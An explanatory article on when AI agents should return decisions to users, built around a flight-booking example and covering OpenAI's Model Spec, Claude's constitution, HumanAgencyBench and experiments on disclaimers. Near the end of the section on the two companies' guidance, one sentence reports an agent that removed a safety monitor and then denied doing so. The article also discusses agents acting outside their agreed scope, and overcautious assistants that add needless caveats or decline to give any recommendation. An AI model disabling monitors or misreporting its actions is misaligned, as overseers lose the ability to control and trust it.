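# When AI agents should explicitly hand decision responsibility back to the human

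## What does it mean for an AI agent to hand a decision back?

An AI agent is a system that can answer questions and also use tools to take actions, such as buying, sending, deleting or running code. The user describes a task in a sentence or two and leaves the agent to work. Sooner or later the agent reaches a point that the instruction did not cover. It may carry on and remind the user that the outcome is their responsibility, ask for approval, or ask a specific question and wait. These responses leave the human in very different positions, though people tend to call all of them "keeping a human in the loop".

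Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for a conference, for under €600. The agent finds two fares. One costs €410, is non-refundable and lands 40 minutes before the opening session. The other costs €560, is refundable and lands the night before. Both fit the instruction. The agent might now do any of the following:

- It buys the €410 fare and reports the booking, adding that users are responsible for checking their bookings.
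- It stops at the payment page and writes only "Shall I continue?"
- It writes: "Two fares fit your budget. The €410 one lands 40 minutes before the opening, and I can't get the money back once I've paid. The €560 one lands the night before and is refundable. Are you willing to risk missing the opening?" Then it waits.

### Disclaimers, permission prompts and handbacks

The line about checking bookings is a *boilerplate disclaimer*, a stock caution or statement of user responsibility that reads the same in every case. It would need almost no rewording for a grocery order. Here it also comes too late, because a user who checks the booking will learn the arrival time only after the €410 is spent.

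The companies that make agents include versions of this line in their contracts. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the user responsible for the actions that agentic features take and for transactions made on the user's behalf, and require the user to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all actions Claude takes for them, and warn against relying on any output or action without independently confirming its accuracy. A contract has to cover every user in advance, so it is reasonable for these terms to leave out arrival times. It is less excusable for an agent to repeat such a line during a task without mentioning the 40 minutes, because by then the agent has that information.

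"Shall I continue?" is a *permission prompt*, a request to allow or deny one action the agent is about to take. Commercial agents often use these prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promised that the agent would request permission before "actions of consequence". Even these three words let the user stop the purchase before any money is spent, which the disclaimer does not. But a user who sees only those words doesn't know that a €560 fare exists. Their "yes" approves the purchase, but the agent has already decided that price matters more than arrival time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on the progress and limits of agentic AI, lists a prompt that arrives after the meaningful decision among the ways approval can fail.

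A fuller prompt would help. "Buy the €410 non-refundable fare, landing 40 minutes before the opening?" is much better than "Shall I continue?", but it still offers one action to allow or deny and doesn't show the alternative. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) distinguishes systems that ask the user to judge whether an action is allowed from systems that ask only after detecting a policy violation. The €410 purchase violates no policy, so an agent of the second kind might never ask about it.

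The message that lays out both fares is a *handback*, a statement by which an agent returns a particular decision to the human and waits for the answer. It belongs at a *decision point*, a moment in a task where the right next step depends on something only the human can settle, such as a preference, a value, a risk to accept or an authority to grant. In the Lisbon case it is mainly a risk. The agent can look up the queue at passport control and the distance to the venue, but not whether an evening's margin is worth €150 to this person.

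Whether a decision point exists also depends on what the agent already knows. If the user's calendar shows them giving the opening address, the €410 fare is barely an option, and asking about it would only annoy them.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, identifies two features of tasks that bear on whether to hand a decision back. One is subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference rather than fact; highly subjective tasks typically need a human to specify the values. The other is reversibility, and the paper calls for stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as executing a trade or sending an email outside the organisation. The Lisbon booking is partly subjective and partly irreversible. The paper also borrows from organisation theory the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions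 that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. It describes this zone as wide in current AI systems, because they comply with any request that triggers no safety rule. It argues that agents should be able to notice when a technically safe request is still ambiguous enough to take to a human.

A handback returns one decision and leaves the rest of the task with the agent. An agent booking a trip, for example, goes back to filling in passenger details once the user has answered. An agent can also return a piece of work without returning a decision. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent pauses when a site requires a login and prompts the user to take over the browser. The user types a password and gives control back without deciding anything about the trip.

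An agent can recommend an option and still hand the decision back, provided it then waits for the human's answer. For example, it might say, "I'd take the €560 fare, but it's your call, because I don't know how much the opening matters to you."

### Clarifying questions, abstentions and refusals

A *clarifying question*, such as "Which airport are you flying from?", is a request for information the agent needs to do what the user wants. It looks a lot like a handback, since in both cases the agent stops and asks.

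In *DelegationBench*, a benchmark of when agents should check with the user, Pochampally (2026) treats the need for permission as a separate reason to ask, which can arise even when the agent has every fact. An agent that finds two files called final_report.pdf has to learn which one the user means, whereas an agent about to delete a file permanently may need approval even if it knows everything about the file. In Pochampally's example, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to follow that instruction. Permanently deleting the thumbnail requires permission, even though the instruction is the same and the agent lacks no information in either case.

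The Lisbon handback does not fit neatly into Pochampally's scheme, where asking permission means that the action is clear and possible but the user should approve it first. In Lisbon, two actions are possible and the user has to choose between them, so a yes-or-no prompt works badly.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks some information and can either search for it again or ask a human whose attention is scarce. That choice only makes sense if searching might work, which suggests a rough test for telling a clarifying question from a handback. An agent that asks for the departure airport is asking a clarifying question, since it could probably find the airport in an old booking confirmation. An agent that needs the user to agree to a risk they have not yet heard about is handing the decision back, because no search can find an agreement the user has not yet given.

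The line is somewhat blurry, because a preference is also information, and an agent with a long memory of someone's travels could guess this one fairly well. But people often have no settled preference until they see the two fares side by side. And even if the agent makes a good guess about what someone would accept, that person has not yet accepted it.

In an *abstention*, the assistant withholds advice or an answer. Here it might say, "I can't advise you on which flight to take." The choice stays with the user, in a sense, but the user has learned nothing about the fares and has to start again from an airline's website. A handback gives the user the decision along with the information needed to make it.

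*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support human agency, also distinguishes asking clarifying questions from deferring important decisions. In its deferral tests, a user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on whatever it answers. The concern is "sourcehood", the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions. An assistant can defer by abstaining, or by setting out the considerations and leaving the verdict to the user, which comes close to a handback. Unlike the users in these tests, who knowingly try to give a decision away, the Lisbon user delegated an errand without knowing that it involved a decision.

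A *refusal* is easier to distinguish from a handback. Pochampally says an agent should refuse when there is a reason against the action other than missing permission or information, such as the harm it would cause. If the Lisbon user told the agent to pay with card details copied from a colleague's email, the agent should decline even if the user said "yes, go ahead", whereas the user's answer to a handback does change what the agent may do next. OpenAI likewise lists user confirmations for high-impact actions and refusals of disallowed tasks as separate safeguards.

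### Three things "responsibility" can mean

"You are responsible for this booking" could mean that the user gets to choose the flight, that the user is at fault if it goes wrong, or that the user has to pay. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this ambiguity in 1968 with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, responsible for the wreck, responsible for his actions according to the doctors, and legally responsible in court, and the word means something different each time. Deborah G. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* calls these role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility, and adds blameworthiness, a sense that depends on the others.

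For agents, three senses of responsibility matter most. *Decision authority* is the standing to settle a question. Hart's role responsibility is close to this, but it covers the duties of a post more than the power to decide. *Blame* is fault. On Johnson's account, we typically blame a person who caused harm by doing something they shouldn't have, or by failing to do something they should have, when they could understand and control what they were doing. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or face a penalty for harm. It often accompanies blame, but under strict liability a company may owe compensation for a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe.

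In the Lisbon case, the contract term that makes the user responsible for transactions is about liability. To the extent that the law upholds it, the user rather than the company bears the loss of the useless €410 ticket. The term does not change who had authority over the purchase, because the agent chose the fare. It also does not clearly shift blame to the user. The user never saw the arrival time and had no control over the purchase, so Johnson's conditions for blaming them are hard to meet.

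By contrast, asking "Are you willing to risk missing the opening?" gives the user authority over the choice but leaves the contract unchanged, so the same terms apply whichever fare the user picks. Some of the blame may shift to the user along with the decision. Someone who takes the €410 fare knowing the risk and arrives late has mostly themselves to blame. But if the agent misread the fare rules and the €560 ticket turns out to be non-refundable as well, the agent's maker is at fault for that, even though the user made the choice.

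Blame can also shift separately from the decision and its cost. A user who arrives late and tells the organisers "my agent booked it" is trying to shift some blame to the agent, but that doesn't change who chose the flight or who paid for it.

Lawmakers could tie responsibility more closely to how an agent hands a decision back. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act inside people's online accounts, suggests that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's scope, and the account holder for, among other things, "knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations". Much would depend on what counts as "knowingly". It is difficult to see what a user who answered yes to "Shall I continue?" knowingly overrode, whereas a user who answered yes to the full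 comparison of fares accepted a risk they had read about.

### From advice to action

All of this mattered less when assistants only gave advice. A chatbot could recommend the €410 fare for bad reasons, but the user still had to open the airline's site, look at the itinerary and press the button. This gave the user a chance to decide without anyone having to design one, and a caution to check the answer fit naturally between the advice and the purchase.

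Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, stress that delegating a whole task differs from taking advice, since the system may plan and carry out actions itself. They describe delegation as an arrangement with several parts, including execution and authority, which a person can hand over separately. The Lisbon user plainly wanted to hand over execution (the searching, the forms and the payment), but it is unclear how much authority they meant to hand over, and they may not have thought about it. Tomašev and colleagues go further and hold that delegation always involves assigning some authority and responsibility, which brings accountability for the outcome.

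Delegation of this kind is growing. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis which found that the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent, Claude Code, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. The paper argues that people inevitably hand over discretion along with the task, because their instructions are short and underspecified. The agent works out what the request means and which actions to take, while the user bears the consequences. The agent also decides how to report back, so in the Lisbon case it decides whether the user hears about the €560 fare.

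## What are assistants told to do, and what do they do?

Companies that build assistants publish documents about how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. OpenAI's is called the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude, its family of models. Both companies want their models to leave a user's decisions to the user, but also to finish tasks without stopping every few minutes. An agent can't fully do both, so it matters when each company tells it to stop.

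### The Model Spec in October 2025

The *Model Spec* gives every instruction a level of authority. In the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), nobody, including developers who build products on the model, can override a *root* rule during a conversation. A *user-level* rule is a default that users and developers can explicitly switch off. Even a hint can override a *guideline*, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as it can at this lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic, but it gave its main sections on agents root authority.

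One of those sections requires the agent and the user to share a clear *scope of autonomy*, which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much money, time or access it may use, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. The agent has to stay inside the scope even if stepping outside seems to be in the user's best interest. If it can't finish the task within the scope, or if a broader one would give a much better result, it has to go back to the user and ask. Every scope also needs a timer, and when it runs out the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI suggests recording all this in a semi-structured form, with fields such as permitted tools and maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it.

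In the same section, OpenAI warns against a scope so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, because it expects the user to get into the habit of confirming everything.

In OpenAI's example, a user planning a business trip to London tells an agent to go ahead and book flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport. Before booking, the agent lists what it will reserve, says it will assume non-stop flights, proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether this sounds right. This is *plan approval*, a request to accept, change or reject a whole course of action before it starts. It works well here because the user never mentioned a budget, and asking lets them correct the proposed figure before the agent books anything.

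But a plan agreed at the start can't cover what the agent finds out later. In the Lisbon case from the previous section, the user had set a limit of €600, and both fares were under it. An agent that bought the €410 ticket would have stayed within its scope.

OpenAI's section on side effects is more helpful for the Lisbon case. It tells the agent to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to avoid bad surprises. Its examples include ticket purchases. If the right trade-off between cost, speed and quality is unclear, the agent should clarify it with the user when that is practical. Otherwise it should make reasonable assumptions that are acceptable across plausible scenarios, and avoid significant risks the user has not approved. An agent could follow this advice by buying the refundable €560 fare without asking. Many users would be happy with that and the others could get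 a refund, but the agent would still have decided for them that an evening's margin was worth €150.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional emails. In the reply OpenAI marks as compliant, the agent warns that mistakes could be hard to undo. It offers to show the list before unsubscribing and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Archiving removes most of the reason to ask about each email, because the user can restore any they turn out to want. This only protects the user's authority if they notice a wrongly archived email, but it takes much less of their attention than answering a string of prompts.

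Outside the agreed scope, the 2025 edition relies mostly on the model's judgment. When a user's intent is unclear, the model should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. It should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. OpenAI does describe situations in which the model should lean towards asking before it does anything costly:

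- The instruction seems at odds with what the user is otherwise trying to do.
- The user may have made a slip, such as leaving out a "not".
- The instruction may have come from somebody else, for example in text that the user pasted from a web page without reading it closely.

The 2025 edition also covers the user's final say, though more briefly. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back on a bad idea but respects the user's decision. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest how to raise the matter but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

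### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The company describes human agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and added defaults on supporting it.

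OpenAI moved the section on side effects from root level to user level, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. This is the most important change for agents, though it is easy to miss. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, regrets the change but reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. That is plausible as far as users are concerned, because the old rule applied within a scope that the user had agreed to, so a user could already authorise many side effects by agreeing to a broad scope.

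Developers are a harder case, because they can override user-level defaults too. A travel company could tell its booking agent to complete purchases quickly and not to mention alternatives. The person booking the flight usually can't see that instruction. Other parts of the *Model Spec*, such as those on honesty, might limit what the company can do, but the rule on side effects is no longer protected at root level.

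The rule has become more specific. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the new edition with the August 2026 edition, in which the rule was still at root level. The model now needs "explicit and specific permission" for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or affect other people in ways that go beyond social norms. It should also show the user the trade-offs between cost, speed and quality when necessary. In the Lisbon case, the new wording supports showing both fares more clearly than the 2025 wording did.

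Under a related instruction that is still at root level, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test or a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

OpenAI's new guidance on agency includes an example of a decision point. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI counts going straight to the order as a violation because it ignores the earlier request, and a flat refusal as a violation because it gives that request too much weight. The compliant reply asks whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. The model has all the facts it needs, but only the user can decide which of the two wishes should take priority.

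The new edition treats learning similarly. If a user has said they want to learn a skill and then asks the model to do the work, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between handing over the task and working on it together. OpenAI adds that the model shouldn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a separate section on memory. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action is costly. In OpenAI's example, an agent has standing permission to pay a user's usual bills automatically, but it asks first if the bank details have changed, because the money may be going to somebody else. Cornelißen also notes that the model should keep what a user said separate from what it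 inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An agent that remembers a user taking a cheap, badly timed flight would therefore be wrong to assume that they always want one.

OpenAI explains its reasoning in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use when something unexpected comes up, but one that privately decides what a person "really" wants undermines that person's agency. So the model can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made. An agent should hand back the Lisbon choice for much the same reason, even if it can guess the answer. The new edition also tells the model to check when it expects that a user might not endorse their own request on reflection, which fits someone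 about to buy the €410 ticket without knowing when it lands.

It is less clear how much the examples will teach a model. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details is open to that criticism, since almost anyone would want to be asked about them. The lava cake example is less open to it, because a reasonable person could defend either of the replies that OpenAI rejects.

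OpenAI is much stricter about human control over the model itself. A new root rule requires the model to cooperate when people with the authority to do so monitor, correct or shut it down. The model may not override their legitimate decisions, even when it is confident in its own judgment. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most other rules are still defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives a reason for this restraint, which is that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society would leave OpenAI deciding moral questions for everyone.

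Users can also settle some of these questions before a task begins. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the company's always-on agents, called dots. Users give each dot goals and custom rules for taking action, and a separate check takes place before it acts. Setting rules in advance suits agents that work while their users are asleep, but people can only write rules for situations they have thought of.

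### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for extreme cases, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, but none concerns when to check with a user.

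Anthropic asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life and other matters within their purview. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the programmer's way.

The constitution also lists needless caveats among the familiar signs of an overcautious assistant, along with lecturing people who didn't ask for it. Anthropic's consumer terms, though, warn users not to rely on any output without checking it independently. The two can coexist because Claude has less reason to repeat a warning in every answer if it is already in the contract, and can save its cautions for cases where it has a specific concern.

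Anthropic notes that waiting for a human during a long task can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways around this, such as asking a question and continuing with other work in the meantime, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should be especially cautious about destructive actions, and pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. OpenAI's 2025 edition gives similar guidance but is stricter, with its agreed scopes and timers. Under either document, an agent could archive old emails with little need to check in but should stop before wiping a disk.

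Neither company can guarantee that its models behave this way. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. As an example, Constantin cites OpenAI's disclosure, a week before the new edition came out, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Researchers have also measured some of the models' more ordinary behaviour at decision points.

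### What models do when users ask them to decide

Sturgeon and colleagues released HumanAgencyBench in September 2025. Its deferral test, "Defer Important Decisions", uses simulated users who promise to act on whatever the model answers. The researchers ran 500 of these tests on 25 models. Another language model scored each reply using a rubric that specified when to deduct points.

The mean score was 39.2%. Anthropic's models did best, with 59.5%, and xAI's did worst, with 17.8%. The wide gap suggests that much of this behaviour depends on how developers train their models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may no longer hold.

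Assistants typically expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. An assistant might tell someone who is thinking of leaving their job that this is a very personal decision, and then tell them to resign. The first statement is close to boilerplate, since it would fit a question about marriage or emigration equally well. The user has promised to do whatever the assistant recommends, so the hesitation probably doesn't give them back any of the decision.

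Whether a clear recommendation should count as a failure is debatable. People often ask friends and doctors for their opinion, and a friend who only replied "what do you think?" would not be much use. In a chat about quitting a job, nothing happens unless the user then resigns.

The test is harder to dismiss because the simulated users have said they will treat the recommendation as a verdict. The model also has very little information about them beyond a paragraph of text, so a judge has good reason to mark down a plain "resign". There is less reason to mark down a reply such as "I'd stay until you have another offer, unless you have savings or the job is making you ill. Do you?", which gives both a position and the conditions it depends on. A judge that deducted points for every clear recommendation would score this reply below one that offered no opinion, even though the user would learn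 more from this one.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the score as a target. A developer could raise it by training a model to decline to recommend anything, which would leave users without advice. The score is more useful for finding replies worth reading. A low score can show that a model readily takes over people's decisions, but a model could score high without helping people decide.

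### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Disclaimers have meanwhile become rare in AI answers to medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of language models on 500 medical questions and found disclaimers in about 26% of answers from 2022 models and about 1% of answers from 2025 models. When models were given mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions to interpret, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from nearly 20% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

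To count as a disclaimer, a statement had to say something about the AI, for instance that it is not a doctor or that its output can't replace professional advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count, so an answer telling a user with chest pain spreading down one arm to call an ambulance immediately would be recorded as having no disclaimer. Most people would prefer that answer to one that guessed the pain was from a pulled muscle and added that the model was not medically qualified.

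So the study shows that one kind of stock sentence has nearly vanished from models' medical answers, not that models stopped sending people to doctors. Sharma and colleagues consider this a loss and want disclaimers that adapt to the clinical context of each answer. How much of a loss it is depends on whether people acted on the old disclaimers, which the next section covers. The figures also can't explain why developers allowed the decline. The dislike of needless caveats in Anthropic's constitution would fit it, but the constitution appeared afterward.

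### When Claude Code stops

Neither of these studies involves an agent at work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) does, because it draws on real sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among other things, Anthropic's researchers looked at why the agent stopped of its own accord before a task was finished:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
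|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Offering a choice was about three times as common as asking for approval. Some of these stops are probably genuine handbacks. If Claude Code asks whether to fix a slow page quickly or spend a day rebuilding it properly, the answer depends on the user's deadline and how long they plan to keep the software. But the 35% would also include questions like which of two near-identical code libraries to use, and many users would have no view on that.

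Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks got harder, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is roughly what one would hope for, since a complex task leaves more unsettled at the start. It fits the constitution's advice to weigh the downsides of each pause, but the pattern alone isn't enough to establish that Claude chose the right moments.

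New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. A later section discusses how attentively they watch. The shift makes the agent's own stops more important, because a user who has turned off permission prompts relies on Claude Code to identify the decisions that the user should make.

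Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they studied only one company's products and used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping. They also say that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops. An even more important limit for handbacks is that the percentages describe only the stops that happened, because nobody counted the decision points at which Claude Code carried on.

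## Do statements of user responsibility change what people do?

An agent that tells its user "you are responsible for checking this booking" gives them a reason to check it. Researchers have tested similar statements in experiments involving medical students, law-school test questions and jars of jellybeans. General reminders often had no measurable effect, but they helped in some experiments, mostly ones where people could look at the evidence again and judge it for themselves.

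### Four steps from a warning to a different decision

Suppose the booking agent from the first section has bought the €410 fare to Lisbon and added its line about checking. The line helps only if the user suspects that something might be wrong, opens the itinerary and spots the problem. Spotting it isn't easy, because the date, the price and the airport all look right. The user then has to do something about it, but the ticket is non-refundable, so they have few options.

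Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review from June, separate these steps. Their subject is how people handle plausible but false answers from AI systems while trying to get something done. They distinguish:

- *skepticism*, recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking
- *attempted verification*, comparing the answer with another source
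- *successful verification*, actually finding the error
- *reliance*, whether the answer affects what the person decides.

People can stop at any of these points. They can also skip some, for example by rejecting an answer without finding anything wrong with it.

Researchers have mostly measured reliance, the last step. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examined it, six examined verification, and only two examined skepticism. So when a warning fails to change decisions, researchers usually cannot tell why. People may not have noticed the warning, or they may have checked carefully and missed the error. A bolder typeface might help with the first problem but not the second.

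In two studies in the review, some people doubted AI but were still influenced by false claims. Spearing and colleagues (2025) warned participants about AI as a source of information. The warning lowered their general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated false claims. Liu and colleagues (2026) planted misinformation in a language model's answers and logged how 77 people worked with the model. Hesitating over a false statement and then accepting it was one of the habits that distinguished the people who relied on the model most.

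Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Such warnings are also the easiest measure for a company to adopt, because the same sentence can be used for every product. Cues about where a system tends to fail seemed to work better. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, participants who read descriptions of an AI system's typical failures caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. A booking agent might tell the user "I often underestimate how long passport control takes", which gives them something specific to look for, unlike "please check your booking".

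Evidence for specific cues is still limited. Researchers have suggested that people might scrutinise some subjects, such as medical advice or numerical claims, more than others, but none of the reviewed studies compared a high-risk subject with a low-risk one in the same design. Advertising may also undo whatever doubt a warning creates, because the company that posts the warning usually advertises the same product as reliable.

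A more basic limitation is that these experiments mostly tested warnings that the AI might be wrong. Saying "you are responsible" tells users that they will bear the consequences, which might motivate them in a way that a warning about error doesn't. The closest messages the main experiments included were instructions to check or verify, so any conclusion about explicit statements of responsibility is an extrapolation.

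### The first experiments, on hedges and reminders

Much of this research began with language models that gave fluent but often wrong answers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. They could also use any other source.

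The researchers divided participants into four groups. The first saw AI answers without hedges. The second saw answers half of which began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The third group's hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". The fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
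| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Compared with plain answers, the first-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy, and both differences were statistically significant. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. Accuracy did not differ clearly between the two hedged groups, so these results are too weak a basis for a policy that requires first-person wording.

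Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so an answer that began "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than one that didn't. Any improvement in accuracy therefore had to come from what people did after reading the hedges. In the first-person group, people searched the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But they were about as accurate on both kinds, so the hedges may also have made them more careful in general.

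This is one of the few experiments with evidence on several of the four steps. When people saw a hedge, their confidence in the AI's answers fell from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, they looked things up more often, and they made fewer mistakes. The first-person hedges only brought accuracy back to roughly that of the group without AI, but this is less discouraging given that the researchers deliberately chose questions on which the AI was wrong half the time. With a system that was right 95% of the time, random hedges could easily do more harm than good by putting people off correct answers.

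People who saw the first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the system again. Their average rating was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers, so a company whose system hedges honestly may lose users to one whose system doesn't.

Kim and colleagues also found a gap between what people did and what they reported. Participants said they had based their answer on the AI's linked sources about 64% to 72% of the time, but they clicked a link only 31% to 35% of the time. Some may have counted reading the link titles as using the sources. Self-reports about disclaimers are no more reliable. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory August survey of 52 people, respondents rated a disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer.

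Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested something closer to a statement of user responsibility. They gave each of 400 people two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. People answered on their own, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers mixed good and bad advice and paid a small bonus for correct answers.

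One group saw the same disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and explained that the model might lack the user's full context. A second group saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink. A third received an argument or a calculation without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The control group saw only the advice.

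Bo and colleagues wanted to know about *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A warning that makes people ignore everything would cut *overreliance*, following advice when it is wrong, but it would also throw away the good advice. So they looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, and calculated a ratio:

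appropriate reliance ratio = share of helpful advice followed ÷ share of unhelpful advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, so they might as well be tossing a coin. The higher the ratio, the better they are at telling the two apart. On the LSAT questions the results were:

| Version of the advice | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | Ratio |
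|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The plain disclaimer did best, and it was the only version whose ratio was significantly better than the control group's (p = 0.04, meaning a gap this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the disclaimer did nothing). The other two also protected people from bad advice, but seemed to discourage them from following some good advice.

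For the jar estimates, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio. An estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues tried three definitions of "following" it, from any movement to almost complete adoption. The ratio rose only slightly under the two looser definitions. Under the strictest, it rose from 1.45 to 1.91, about as much as on the LSAT questions, but even that rise could have been due to chance.

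The researchers suggest that the length and detail of the advice may explain the difference between the tasks. Another possible explanation is that people can check an LSAT answer by rereading the argument, but learn little by looking longer at a photograph of jellybeans. The experiment made this difference larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources. People who read "remember to verify" could therefore only think again, which helps with logic questions.

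The LSAT result is encouraging but fragile. It is based on two questions per person and one significant comparison among many, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. The disclaimer also did not significantly change how many final answers people got right. Participants were seeing it for the first time, on a handful of questions, and Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working once users had seen it hundreds of times, since people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

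### What followed

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues single out a second study by Kim and others, from 2025, as the cleanest evidence so far on which additions to an answer are worth having. Explanations on their own made people rely more on the AI's answers, right or wrong. Links to sources, and visible inconsistencies in a wrong explanation, were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. The reviewers think a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

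This matters because an agent asked to be "transparent" often responds with more explanation. A paragraph on why the €410 fare is good value might make the user more comfortable with it, but a link to the itinerary beside the conference programme would let them see the 40 minutes for themselves.

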